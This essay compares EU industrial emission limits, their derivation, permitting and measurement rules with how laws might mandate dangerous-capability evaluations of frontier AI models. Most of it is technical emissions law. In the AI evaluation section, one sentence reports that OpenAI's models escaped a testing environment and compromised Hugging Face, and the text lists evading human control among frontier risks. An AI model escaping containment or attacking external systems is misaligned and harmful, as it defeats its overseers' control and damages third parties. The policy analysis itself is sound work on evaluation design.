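# Performance levels versus prescribed techniques: EU emission levels as a model for AI evaluation mandates

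## Three kinds of safety rule and the two fields compared

The European Union controls pollution from large industrial plants mainly through numerical emission limits. For each industry, EU decisions set out the range of emissions that well-run plants achieve, and each plant's permit sets a limit based on that range. The operator largely chooses how to stay under it. More recently, lawmakers have begun to require tests of the most capable AI models, because these models may have abilities that could cause serious harm. They have to decide how much of the testing to prescribe. The emissions system seems to offer a model, in which the law fixes the result and leaves the means open. Whether AI law can use this approach depends on how much choice the emissions system really leaves to operators, and on whether an AI test produces a result comparable to an emissions measurement.

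### Technique, performance and management rules

A regulator can step in at different points in a firm's work. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguished the planning stage, the acting stage and the output stage, and matched each with a type of rule. A technique rule prescribes what equipment or procedure a firm must use, so it applies to how the firm acts. A performance rule prescribes a result and leaves the means open; it applies to what comes out at the end. A management rule requires a firm to plan, assess, document and review its own risk control. It applies to planning, and in its pure form it fixes neither the equipment nor the result. (Coglianese and Lazer's own terms are technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation.)

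Under a technique rule, a regulator might order a factory whose chimney emits dust to fit a named type of filter. An inspector can check this more or less by looking. But the filter is only a proxy for clean air. Unless the rule also covers maintenance, the factory may comply even if its filter bags are torn and dust pours out. The rule also gives the owner little reason to look for a cheaper or better way of catching dust, because the factory would get no credit for using it.

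Under a performance rule, the regulator sets a dust limit, such as a daily average of 10 milligrams per cubic metre of gas (an illustrative figure). The owner may meet it by fitting a filter, washing the gas, changing the raw material or running the plant differently. The inspector no longer has to check the filter but needs a reliable measurement, and owners can manipulate measurements. The simplest trick is to blow clean air into the chimney. If gas with 20 milligrams of dust per cubic metre is mixed with an equal volume of clean air, it comes out at 10. The factory then meets the limit while emitting as much dust per hour as before. EU law prevents this trick by disregarding any dilution before the gas leaves the plant.

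Under a management rule, the factory owner has to write a dust-control plan and follow it. The plan lists where dust arises, what the factory will do about each source, who monitors it, what happens when something breaks, and when the managers will review the plan. An inspector reads the plan and checks the records against it. A diligent owner may well find a source of dust that no regulator had thought of, but a careless one can write an impressive plan and still let dust spread through the neighbourhood.

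Management rules are probably the least familiar of the three kinds, though they are common. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at every step of production, find the points where they could control those hazards, and set a limit for each point. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the firm chooses the limits itself and needs no prior approval for its plan, although government inspectors can review the plan and the records and take their own samples. A management rule can therefore lead to numerical limits, but the firm chooses them, whereas under a performance rule the regulator does.

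Each design places a different burden on the regulator. A technique rule requires the regulator to know which equipment works. A performance rule requires a measurable result. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that management rules can be an effective choice when firms differ a lot from one another and when regulators have trouble monitoring the output. That is not a verdict against the older designs: Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, credited both emission levels and specified control technologies with having spurred firms to invest in cleaner production. (Liability for harm is a further tool, but it works through penalties after the damage and gives the factory no specific instruction about filters, limits or plans beforehand.)

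### The Industrial Emissions Directive

The Industrial Emissions Directive is a 2010 EU law that requires permits for large industrial plants and large livestock farms to control their pollution. According to ClientEarth (2025), an environmental law organisation, the installations under the 2010 version accounted for around 20% of the EU's pollutant emissions to air by mass, around 20% of those to water, and about 40% of its greenhouse gas emissions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024) revised the law, and member states had until 1 July 2026 to write the revision into national law.

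Permit conditions must be based on the best available techniques (BAT), which are the most effective techniques that are practicable for an industrial sector. The *FAQs* of EU-BRITE, the European Commission's bureau for research on industrial emissions, reproduce the legal meaning of each word. "Techniques" covers the technology and how people design, build, maintain and operate it, so a BAT can include a maintenance routine as well as a filter. "Available" means that the sector could adopt the technique on economically and technically viable terms. "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole, so a plant can't reduce its air pollution by polluting a river instead.

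To identify these techniques, the Commission organises an exchange of information between member states, the industries concerned, environmental organisations and the EU's chemicals agency. They compare the techniques that plants already use and the resulting emissions. The exchange produces a long reference document, and the Commission adopts its operative part as a binding decision, known as the BAT conclusions. These list the best available techniques for the sector and their associated emission levels, usually as ranges. The Commission aims to review each reference document every eight years.

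The Commission leaves the limit for each plant to the competent authority, the public body responsible for the permit. The authority writes an emission limit value into the permit, which the plant's emissions may not exceed. Since the 2024 revision, it has had to choose the strictest value that the plant can achieve with BAT, starting from an assessment that the operator supplies. Article 15(2) requires it to set the value "without prescribing the use of any technique or specific technology". For example, the authority can set a dust limit and justify it by what good filters achieve, but the limit itself may not require the owner to buy a particular filter.

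This makes the core of the Directive a performance rule. The Directive also contains a management rule, Article 14a, which requires operators to run an environmental management system with objectives, performance indicators, corrective measures and an inventory of hazardous chemicals, and to have an outside auditor check it at least every three years. The 2024 text gave most operators until 1 July 2027 to comply, but that date may change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify parts of the law. The Brussels Times' *EU plans to cut red tape on batteries, emissions and data sharing* reported in June 2026 that member states had agreed a position for talks with the European Parliament, with a deadline of July 2030.

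The Directive also contains something like a technique rule, but it applies to measuring emissions rather than reducing them. The 2024 revision empowers the Commission to set the measuring method for assessing whether a plant complies with its limits. Operators are free to choose how they reduce emissions but have much less freedom in how they demonstrate compliance.

### Evaluating frontier AI models

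A foundation model, such as those behind today's chatbots, is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the term "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could have abilities that pose a severe risk to public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out destructive cyberattacks, and evading human control. They chose the word "could" deliberately, because much of what they proposed applies before anyone knows whether a given model has such an ability.

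A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. To test what a model can do, an evaluator interested in hacking might give it fifty practice networks with known weaknesses and count how many it breaks into. The evaluator could also check whether the model attacks a network without being told to, which would test its tendencies, and whether a determined user could talk it out of refusing, which would test what it can be made to do. Each test may reveal little about the other two.

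To run such a test, evaluators put software around the model, called the test harness, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A model that cannot run commands will not break into any networks, however much it knows about them. Evaluators must also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability through better prompts, more tools, further training or a larger computing budget. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares practice at eight AI developers, gives examples of elicitation from developers' own reports, such as flexible limits on the amount of text a model may process and repeated attempts at the same task.

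The number of attempts allowed shows how much such choices can matter. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a certain task on each attempt. If evaluators give it five independent attempts and count the task as solved when any one succeeds (a scoring rule called pass@5), the same model's chance of success rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The 67% figure matters more when an attacker can retry freely, and the 20% figure when the attacker gets only one chance.

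A low score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators failed to bring it out. A low dust reading from a properly placed instrument is usually not ambiguous in this way. The evaluators' failure is called under-elicitation, and signatories to the EU's code of practice for AI developers are expected to minimise it.

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating frontier models. Dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Developers find it hard to prevent misuse once a model is in use. Models can also spread quickly, so by the time anyone discovers a danger, it may be too late to act. The first reason is the main argument for evaluations, since a developer cannot guard against an ability it does not know about. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and proposed that developers assess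 risks with the help of evaluations, let outside experts scrutinise the models, and base release decisions on the results.

Legislators have since taken up part of this programme. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, pointed to the EU's AI Act, which requires evaluations of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category that the European Commission expects to cover only a small number of providers. Reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, have added pressure. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, published after those reports, said that policymakers in 2026 were placing growing emphasis on independent testing before deployment.

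AI evaluations became mandatory before there was a settled way to do them. In a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft guidance for automated tests of language models. It acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for measuring and evaluating AI, published advice for third-party evaluators that builds on NIST's document and adds guidance on elicitation. The EU's emissions regulators, by contrast, can draw on the records of plants that already use the techniques in question.

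### The two questions

A dust emission limit works because dust is a physical quantity that an instrument can measure at a definite point, the mouth of the chimney. Two competent teams measuring the same chimney under the same conditions should get similar numbers, and more dust is worse, other things equal. It is far from obvious that a model's score on a hacking test has any of these properties. If no measure in AI evaluation has them, a law that sets required results and leaves the choice of technique open would have no reliable measure on which to base its requirements.

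A mandate can prescribe the method of evaluation or its result. This choice is separate from how detailed the law should be, though the two are easy to confuse. Schuett and colleagues contrast a broad principle, that frontier systems should be safe and secure, with a specific rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities according to a set protocol. Their contrast is mainly about precision, but a rule can be precise about a result (10 milligrams per cubic metre) or vague about a method (use good filters).

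A chimney has a filter that reduces dust and a meter that measures it. An AI evaluation resembles the meter because it does not make a model safer by itself. Safeguards such as refusal training, output filters or limits on who gets access make it safer. EU law lets operators choose their filters, but this is not a precedent for letting AI developers choose how their models are evaluated.

"Result", too, has two meanings. It can mean a finding about the model, such as that it broke into fewer than five of the fifty practice networks. It can also mean the quality of the evaluation, such as that the test would very probably have exposed a serious hacking ability if the model had one. For the chimney, the first corresponds to a dust reading below the limit and the second to a meter that is accurate to within a stated margin. A result can be good in either sense without being good in the other.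 For example, a careless test can produce a reassuring finding about a dangerous model. A mandate that doesn't specify a method could require either kind of result, and a developer who wanted to do as little as possible would respond quite differently to each.

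## What a BAT-associated emission level is and what it leaves to the operator

A BAT-associated emission level, or BAT-AEL, connects the best available techniques with a plant's permit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012), which contains guidance for drawing up these levels, reproduces the legal definition from Article 3(13) of the Industrial Emissions Directive. A BAT-AEL is the range of emission levels that plants obtain under normal operating conditions with one or more of the best available techniques, expressed as an average over a stated period and under stated reference conditions.

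A coal-fired power station can serve as the example throughout. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/2326* (2021) contains the BAT conclusions for large combustion plants, those with a heat input of 50 megawatts or more. It readopted a 2017 text unchanged after a court annulled the original decision at Poland's request. One table sets BAT-AELs for nitrogen oxides (NOx), polluting gases that form during combustion. For an existing boiler that burns pulverised coal and has a heat input of at least 300 megawatts, the BAT-AEL is 65–150 milligrams per cubic metre as a yearly average and <85–165 as a daily average. Footnotes change the figures for some plants.

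### The definition, part by part

Normal operating conditions exclude start-ups, shutdowns, leaks, malfunctions and momentary stoppages. If the boiler emitted 500 milligrams per cubic metre during a six-hour start-up and 110 for the other eighteen hours (illustrative figures), its average for the day would be about 208, well above 165. If start-ups counted, regulators would have to raise the limit for every day of the year to allow for days with start-ups, or accept that plants would break the law whenever they started up.

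The exclusion gives operators an incentive to classify any hour of high emissions as abnormal. A separate Commission decision therefore defines when start-up and shutdown periods begin and end. Under the BAT conclusions, operators should also have a plan to keep emissions down during abnormal conditions, and record what happened and how they responded. Monitoring continues, but less strictly. Measuring one typical start-up in detail each year may be enough to estimate emissions from the others.

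The averaging period matters because emissions fluctuate. A boiler that emits 140 on 364 days of the year and 500 on the remaining day has a yearly average of about 141, so it meets the yearly level but exceeds the daily one. A boiler that emits 165 every day meets the daily level but exceeds the yearly one. Under the 2021 decision, a plant must meet both. Without a stated period, "150 milligrams" could mean a limit for every single hour or an average over twelve months, and an operator would prefer the second, more lenient reading.

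Under the definitions, a daily average is the average of the valid hourly averages over 24 hours. An hourly average is valid only if the measuring system was neither under maintenance nor malfunctioning. If an operator measures only from time to time, the value is the average of three consecutive measurements of at least 30 minutes each.

Emission levels need reference conditions because a concentration is a mass divided by a volume, and the volume of a gas depends on its temperature, pressure and moisture content. The combustion levels refer to dry gas at 0 °C and normal atmospheric pressure, so they are given in milligrams per "normal" cubic metre (mg/Nm³). Flue gas takes up nearly 50% more space at 130 °C than at 0 °C, so without this correction the same mass of NOx would give a reading about a third lower.

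Oxygen makes a further difference. A boiler takes in more air than the fuel needs, and the surplus dilutes the flue gas. The decision therefore sets a reference oxygen content: 6% by volume for solid fuels, 3% for liquid and gaseous fuels in boilers, and 15% for the same fuels in gas turbines and engines. Operators convert their readings with this equation:

E_R = E_M × (21 − O_R) / (21 − O_M)

E_M is the measured concentration, and O_M is the measured oxygen content in per cent. E_R is the concentration converted to the reference oxygen content, O_R. The 21 is the approximate percentage of oxygen in air.

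The equation treats flue gas as a mixture of surplus air and burnt gas with no oxygen left in it. For a reading of 100 mg/Nm³ at 10% oxygen, air makes up 10/21 of the mixture and burnt gas 11/21, so the burnt gas alone would contain 100 × 21/11, or about 191 mg/Nm³. At the 6% reference, burnt gas makes up 15/21 of the mixture, which lowers the concentration to about 136 mg/Nm³. The two steps combine into 100 × 15/11 ≈ 136.

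The conversion can reverse a comparison. A second boiler with a reading of 120 at 5% oxygen looks dirtier than the first, but its converted value is 120 × 15/16, or about 113. If both permits set a limit of 130, the boiler with the lower raw reading is the one in breach. (The equation becomes delicate as the measured oxygen approaches 21%. At 18% the multiplier is 5, and at 18.5% it is already 6, so a small error in the oxygen reading has a large effect.)

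The same calculation prevents an operator from lowering the result by blowing clean air into the chimney. Suppose the gas contains 200 mg/Nm³ at 6% oxygen and the operator adds an equal volume of air. The reading falls to 100 mg/Nm³, but the oxygen content rises to 13.5%, so correcting to 6% oxygen gives 100 × 15/7.5 = 200 mg/Nm³ again. The general rule against counting dilution, in Article 15(1), is still needed because many processes don't involve combustion. Exhaust from a paint shop, for example, is already mostly air, so its oxygen content would not reveal the added air.

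The same principle applies to water, with one exception. If a factory sends its waste water to an outside treatment plant, the authority may take that plant's effect into account when it sets the factory's limit. Since 2024, the Directive has allowed this only if the treatment plant is designed and equipped to remove the pollutants in question, and the total load reaching the river is no higher than if the factory had met the limits for direct discharge. Other conditions protect the treatment plant's operation and staff.

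A concentration can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Suppose a factory releases one kilogram of a pollutant in 100 cubic metres of water, which is 10 milligrams per litre. If it then halves its water use, the concentration doubles to 20 milligrams per litre, although the river receives no more of the pollutant. For such cases, the European Commission's 2012 guidance allows levels to be expressed as specific loads, meaning the mass of pollutant per tonne of product or raw material. The choice of unit affects whether a performance rule is fair, and experts have to make it before they look for a number.

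### Why the level is a range, and where its ends come from

Recital 29 of the 2024 revision gives the reasons for using ranges. (Recitals are the numbered statements of reasons at the start of an EU law.) The same technique does not perform equally well in every installation, some techniques do not suit some installations, and some combinations work better against one pollutant than another. The 2012 guidance also cites differences in product quality, design, construction, size and capacity. The range thus describes variation among plants that all apply BAT, not how accurately a particular plant has been measured.

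A single limit of 65 mg/Nm³ would put many existing coal boilers in breach even though they use techniques that EU law counts as the best available, while a limit of 150 would give operators of the cleanest boilers no legal reason to keep their emissions lower. For new boilers of the same type, the range is much narrower, 65–85 as a yearly average, presumably because designers can plan for good equipment from the start, while owners of old boilers have to retrofit it.

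During the exchange of information, a technical working group does most of the work of deriving a range, and a Commission bureau in Seville coordinates it. The group's experts collect emission data from individual plants and information on how each plant measures and averages its emissions. The 2024 revision limited the exchange of information for each reference document to four years and tightened the handling of business secrets. Industry representatives and environmental organisations normally see confidential plant data only in anonymised form.

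The group then sets the two ends of the range. For the lower end, it starts from what the best-performing technique achieves in real plants under normal operating conditions. It may reject that performance, for instance because the plant with the lowest NOx does badly on some other pollutant, but the reference document must then give the reason. For the upper end, the guidance says only that the group derives it "by considering the range of performance" associated with the technique. The group may round the values to allow for limited data or measurement uncertainty.

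The guidance leaves a lot to judgement. It sets no percentile for either end of the range, such as the level that 90% of plants achieve. Solid evidence from a single installation anywhere in the world can support classifying a technique as BAT, provided the group thoroughly assesses whether the rest of the sector could use it. When experts disagree, the reference document records the dissenting views that meet the guidance's criteria and how much support they had.

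Industry has objected to this looseness. In *Systematic approach for deriving suitable BAT-AEL ranges* (2015), a joint paper published by the European metals association Eurometaux, several regulated sectors asked for a fixed method. They proposed setting the upper end of the range at the maximum emissions observed at plants that apply BAT, and the lower end above the lowest of those maxima. They reasoned that a permit limit is a ceiling, so it has to accommodate the worst period of normal operation.

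Three imaginary plants, all applying BAT, illustrate the proposal's effect. Their typical daily values are 70, 100 and 140, and their highest daily values are 90, 130 and 190. A range based on typical values would be 70–140. The sectors' method would give an upper end of 190 and a lower end somewhere above 90. The sectors are right that the third plant would break a daily limit of 140 on its bad days, although it uses an approved technique. But a maximum is a poor basis for a rule. One badly run day at one plant could set the upper end for the whole sector, and the maximum would tend to rise as the group collected more data. The range would also exclude the best plant's typical value of 70.

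Eurometaux's *Systematic approach for deriving suitable BAT-AELs ranges* (2017) repeated the request with more conditions. The sectors wanted to exclude results from techniques with limited use in the EU and results whose measurement did not comply with EU standards. The second demand is hard to dispute. The first would make it harder for a new and better technique to affect the range, and the signatories were the firms that the limits bind. But they had identified a real weakness, since two competent working groups could derive different ranges from the same data. Some details of the 2012 guidance may have changed, because the 2024 revision required the Commission to amend it by 1 July 2026.

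### What the operator may choose

The definition of BAT in the consolidated Directive (European Union, 2024) refers to the suitability of techniques for "providing the basis for emission limit values", so the technique is evidence that a numerical limit is achievable.

The BAT conclusions put the operator's freedom of technique into words. The listed techniques are "neither prescriptive nor exhaustive", and an operator may use others that protect the environment at least equally well. For NOx from coal, the European Commission's 2021 decision says that BAT is to use "one or a combination of" the following:

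| Technique | How it works | Limits on its use |
|---|---|---|
| Combustion optimisation | Better control of the burning process, usually alongside other techniques | Generally applicable |
| Other primary techniques, such as staged air supply or low-NOx burners | Less NOx forms in the first place | The boiler's design may affect the choice and the performance |
| Selective non-catalytic reduction (SNCR) | Ammonia or a similar substance reacts with NOx in the hot gas | Wide boilers may prevent even mixing; highly variable loads may be a problem in plants that run less than 1,500 hours a year |
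| Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) | The same kind of reaction, with the help of a catalyst | Not for plants under 300 megawatts that run less than 500 hours a year; not generally for plants under 100 megawatts; possible obstacles when refitting existing plants that run few hours |
| Combined techniques for NOx and sulphur oxides | One system removes both | Case by case, depending on the fuel and the combustion process |

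The last column helps the operator when a technique won't fit, since nobody can expect a small plant that runs for 400 hours a year to install a catalyst. It also means that some plants have fewer techniques to choose from than others.

The limit itself may narrow the operator's choice of technique further, since the strict end of a range leaves less freedom than the lax end. With a limit of 140 mg/Nm³, one operator might comply using low-NOx burners and injected ammonia, and another using a catalyst. At a limit of 70, the first operator would probably have to buy a catalyst too, even though the permit mentions no equipment. The same decision also sets a BAT-AEL of <3–10 mg/Nm³ for the unreacted ammonia that escapes from both SNCR and SCR. According to the decision, plants can achieve the lower end with SCR, while the upper end corresponds to SNCR without wet cleaning of the gas. An authority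 that set the ammonia limit at 3 would therefore come close to prescribing SCR.

The wording also varies between conclusions. For general combustion performance, BAT is an "appropriate combination" of measures such as maintenance, good equipment design and choice of fuel. For the overall performance of coal boilers, the decision lists only one technique, an integrated combustion process that includes primary measures against NOx. The 2012 guidance also lets the working group state that certain techniques are *not* BAT, for reasons such as poor performance or unreliability. Whatever technique the operator of a coal boiler picks, the decision calls for monitoring to prescribed standards, and NOx must generally be monitored continuously.

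### Where the choice ends

Some BAT conclusions set no numerical level. One requires the operator to design, run and maintain the cleaning equipment so that it works at optimal capacity and availability. Another suggests reducing noise by closing doors and windows, avoiding noisy activities at night and putting up barriers. The conclusions on the plan for start-ups and malfunctions and on the environmental management system also set no numerical level.

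The clause about equally good techniques formally covers these conclusions too, but it is much harder to use here. An operator with an unusual NOx technique can show a reading of 120 against a limit of 140, but an operator who prefers another noise measure to closed windows has no level to compare it with, so the authority has to judge the measure itself. In practice, the listed technique becomes the standard. Operators' freedom to choose techniques under the EU system therefore depends on a numerical level, and copying that freedom into another field without first checking that a usable number exists there would be a mistake.

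Article 14a makes an environmental management system a legal duty, so an operator can't do without one by pointing to low emissions. The BAT conclusions for combustion plants list nine general features of the system, from senior management's commitment to regular comparison with the rest of the sector. Seven more are specific to combustion and include quality control of fuels and plans for waste, dust, noise and odour. An operator may drop one of these seven if an assessment shows that it is unnecessary, but has to record the decision and the reasons. The system's level of detail may vary with the size and complexity of the plant.

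The 2024 revision added levels for environmental performance to those for emissions. Environmental performance covers the consumption of materials, water and energy, their efficient use and reuse, and the generation of waste. Recital 27 sets two conditions for making the new levels binding. The processes must be similar and highly uniform across the EU in matters such as energy sources, raw materials and products, and the data from the exchange of information must be sufficiently robust. Where performance depends heavily on the circumstances of the process, the BAT conclusions should contain only indicative benchmarks, which operators take into account in their management systems.

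For existing coal-fired units with a heat input of at least 1,000 megawatts, the 2021 decision gives a net electrical efficiency range of 33.5–44%, determined in a test at full load. An owner can't easily move an old power station from one end of that range to the other, because much of its efficiency was fixed when it was built.

Article 15(4) implements the recital by requiring the authority to write the binding ranges from the BAT conclusions into the permit. Within those ranges, the authority sets binding limits for water but only indicative levels for waste and other resources. Member states may leave out energy-efficiency requirements for units whose carbon dioxide emissions fall under the EU's emissions trading system. Exceptions are also easier to justify than for pollutants, because under Article 15(6) it can be enough that compliance would have a significant economic impact due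 to the plant's location or technical characteristics.

The EU has regulated factories with numerical levels for decades, but its lawmakers declined to make a level binding where plants differ too much or data are scarce. Anyone proposing a binding level for AI models could likewise be asked to show that the models are similar enough and that there is enough data.

### From the range to the permit

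Under the earlier wording, preserved in the UK's copy of *Article 15 Emission limit values, equivalent parameters and technical measures*, a permit had to ensure that emissions under normal operating conditions did not exceed the BAT-AELs. A limit at the top of the range satisfied that requirement, so an authority could set the coal boiler's limit at 150.

Many authorities set roughly the least strict values allowed. *Questions and Answers on Revised EU rules on Industrial Emissions*, the Commission's explanation of its proposal for the revision, put the share of permits with such values at about 80%. (It calls them the "lowest legally allowed values", which must mean the lowest standard and hence the highest number.) It does not explain how the Commission arrived at the figure, which is best treated as a rough estimate. But the lawmakers evidently agreed that this was a problem, since recital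 29 states that the practice had jeopardised a high level of environmental protection and discouraged the frontrunners from adopting more effective techniques.

A boiler that could run at 90 mg/Nm³ but has a limit of 150 may legally emit two thirds more NOx than it needs to. Its owner may save money by doing so, for example by using less ammonia. The range was supposed to allow for differences between plants, but these permits gave every plant the allowance meant for the weakest.

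The new duty in Article 15(3) to set the strictest achievable limit is meant to end this practice. The operator's assessment must analyse whether the plant could meet the strictest end of the range and demonstrate the best overall performance the plant can achieve. The starting point has therefore moved from 150 to 65, and under recital 29 a laxer value is justified only if the operator demonstrates that BAT does not allow the plant to do better.

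The operator knows the plant better than the authority does and has an interest in understating what it can achieve. To help the authority, under recital 29, BAT conclusions should describe the circumstances in which plants reach the lower levels. Some of the operator's arguments will be sound. For example, injecting more ammonia can reduce NOx but may let more ammonia escape, and the authority must take such side effects into account. Member states may avoid some individual disputes by adopting general rules for categories of similar installations, provided that those rules also set the strictest achievable values.

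The meaning of "achievable" is less clear. Suppose a boiler with burners and SNCR can get down to 130, and a catalyst would bring it down to 70. The strictest achievable limit is 130 if "achievable" means the best the existing equipment can do, but 70 if it means the best the site could do with any applicable BAT, in which case the owner has to invest. The phrase "applying BAT in the installation" seems to favour the second reading, at least where a catalyst is technically and economically viable. On that reading, the 2024 revision reduced the operator's freedom in practice to choose techniques, although the ban on prescribing them stayed in place.

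The Commission has since published its own guidance on the revised Directive. According to NNDKP (2026), a Romanian law firm, the Questions and Answers in the EU's Official Journal of 15 September 2026 clarify emission limit values, the assessment of BAT-AELs, mandatory and indicative performance levels, and environmental management systems. This guidance can steer the authorities, but only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation of the Directive.

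A permit limit may use a different averaging period or different reference conditions from the BAT-AEL, but the authority must then check the monitoring results at least once a year to make sure that emissions have stayed within the BAT-AEL. The limit must be stricter than the BAT-AEL range where the local air or water would otherwise fail to meet EU quality standards. It can be less strict than the range under Article 15(5), which allows an exception if meeting the BAT-AEL would lead to "disproportionately higher costs compared to the environmental benefits".

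This exception applies only to costs caused by the plant's location or local environmental conditions, or by its technical characteristics. An operator's general financial trouble does not count. For example, an operator might qualify if a cramped site made a catalyst cost €60 million for benefits worth €10 million (the figures are invented). The comparison requires a monetary value for cleaner air, which authorities in different countries can calculate differently. The Commission therefore has to adopt a standard method, and the recitals mention the value of a statistical life, a conventional sum for preventing one death, as a possible part of it.

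The authority must also publish its reasons in an annex to the permit and reconsider the exception at least every four years. It may not set limits above those fixed in the Directive's own annexes, allow significant pollution or put environmental quality standards at risk. A separate exception for crises, such as a severe shortage of energy, lasts three months and can be extended by up to three more.

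These changes will reach existing plants slowly. Under the transitional rules, an existing installation remains subject to the old version of the Directive until the Commission adopts new BAT conclusions for its sector or the authority updates its permit. The recitals set a final limit of 12 years for activities the Directive already covered. An existing coal boiler may therefore keep its emission limit of 150 for some time.

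The 2025 simplification proposal, which the European Commission described as "limited and targeted amendments", is still pending. According to the Commission's slides, *Environment Omnibus Package* (2026), all 16 member states that had commented supported simplification while stressing the need to maintain environmental standards. EURACOAL's *Position Paper on Environmental Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the coal industry and complained that the 2024 revision would bring considerable extra costs and bureaucracy.

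Most of the cuts concern management rules. The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would abolish the EU-wide duty to have the environmental management system audited, although member states could still require audits of systems that do not follow a recognised standard. It would also end the duty to publish information from the system online and delete the transformation plans, in which operators were to describe how they would become cleaner and climate-neutral. A narrower duty to keep an overview of hazardous substances would replace the present inventory. The mandate makes a smaller change to emission limits. It would lift some of the fixed NOx limits in the annexes for hydrogen combustion, because burning hydrogen produces no carbon dioxide but more NOx than those limits allowed for. None of these amendments changes the duty to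 set the strictest achievable limit.

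## How emissions are measured and why the measuring method is prescribed

An emission limit can replace equipment requirements only if measurements are comparable across plants. EU law therefore prescribes which methods operators use, how often they measure and how they calibrate their instruments. The 2024 revision also called for common rules for calculating from the readings whether a plant complies.

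### Standard methods and minimum frequencies

The law ranks measuring standards, starting with EN standards, which come from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. If there is no suitable EN standard, operators may use one from ISO, the worldwide standards body, or another international or national standard, provided that it yields data "of an equivalent scientific quality". The BAT conclusions for combustion plants apply this order to measurements at the chimney. In 2024, the European Union extended it to quality control in the laboratories that do the monitoring, through a new Article 16(3).

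The pending simplification proposal would phase in the laboratory rule, applying it to an existing plant only when the authority updates that plant's permit for other reasons. According to the European Commission, the rule is one of three that would otherwise force authorities to start revising all permits in July 2026.

Hydrogen chloride (HCl), an acidic gas from burning waste and coal, shows why the law prescribes the measuring method. A laboratory can measure the HCl gas itself with infrared light, or it can pass the flue gas through water and measure all the chlorides that dissolve. If the flue gas also contains other chlorides, the second method gives a higher figure. Suppose the limit is 10 mg/Nm³ and the two methods give 8 and 11 for the same gas. Whether the plant complies then depends on which method is used, even though neither laboratory has made a mistake.

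An operator free to choose the measuring method would presumably pick the one that gives lower readings. Even if the operator chooses honestly, the uncertainty of the result has to include any systematic difference between the standard methods the permit allows, as Lighea Speziale, an environmental consultant, and Rod Robinson of the UK's National Physical Laboratory explained in Envirotech Online in 2022. Prescribing one method removes that part of the uncertainty.

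The BAT conclusions also set minimum monitoring frequencies. Operators of large coal boilers must generally monitor NOx continuously, but they need to check most metals other than mercury only once a year. An annual check can consist of just three half-hour measurements, which cover an hour and a half of the year's 8,760 hours. The operator usually knows when the measuring team will arrive and can make sure that the plant runs well during the visit. Continuous monitoring makes this much harder, but it isn't practical for every pollutant. Speziale and Robinson give the example of dioxins, which are so dilute that a laboratory usually has to collect gas for several hours to have enough to detect.

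### Quality assurance of continuous monitors

A continuous monitor is an automated instrument that works for years in or beside a hot, dusty and often wet chimney. The European standard EN 14181 prescribes four stages for keeping its readings trustworthy, which Speziale (2019) presented in *Workshop on Implementation of BAT Conclusions for Waste Incineration*.

The first stage, Quality Assurance Level 1 (QAL1), concerns the choice of instrument. The manufacturer has the model tested to find how influences such as supply voltage change its readings, and the tester combines these effects into one figure for measurement uncertainty, the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the quantity measured. The Directive sets a maximum uncertainty, and the monitor may account for only 75% of it. The rest is for the auxiliary instruments that measure pressure, temperature, oxygen and moisture,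 which the operator needs to convert readings to reference conditions.

QAL2 is the calibration of the monitor at the plant. A testing team measures the flue gas alongside the monitor, using the standard reference method for the pollutant. The team collects at least 15 valid pairs of readings and fits a line to them that converts the monitor's signal into a concentration. Bottled gas of known composition is not enough for this calibration because it lacks the other substances in real flue gas that can disturb the instrument, and testing with it can't show whether the monitor samples gas from a representative spot in the chimney.

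The team then checks how far the pairs scatter. The monitor passes if

s_D ≤ k_v × σ₀, with σ₀ = p × E / 1.96

Here s_D is the standard deviation of the differences between the paired readings, and k_v is a test value (0.976 for 15 pairs). E is the emission limit, and p is the maximum uncertainty as a share of that limit. In the Directive, this maximum is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, so dividing it by 1.96 gives a standard deviation.

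For NOx, p is 20% of the limit, so the monitor must be more precise when the limit is stricter. With a limit of 150 mg/Nm³, the permitted half-width is 30, σ₀ is about 15.3, and s_D may be at most about 14.9. With a limit of 65, s_D may be at most about 6.5. A monitor with an s_D of 10 would therefore pass at a plant with the 150 limit but fail at one with the 65 limit.

QAL3 consists of regular checks for drift between calibrations. The operator typically feeds the monitor a gas without the pollutant and one with a known concentration of it, and plots the results over time. One odd value may be noise, but a steady trend means the monitor needs adjusting. The fourth stage is the annual surveillance test, in which a testing team takes a smaller set of parallel measurements to check whether the calibration line is still valid. These later checks matter because an error in the line affects every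 reading, and according to Speziale and Robinson, a plant may use the same line for three years.

### How well laboratories agree

The testing team calibrates the monitor, so any error the team makes carries over into the monitor's readings. The main formal safeguard is accreditation under EN ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. An accredited laboratory must have a procedure for dealing with uncertainty and apply it whenever it reports results. It should already be able to state an estimated uncertainty for each measurement, according to the European Commission's *Article 15a of the IED 2.0*, a November 2024 letter to the member states, industries and environmental organisations that advise it on industrial emissions.

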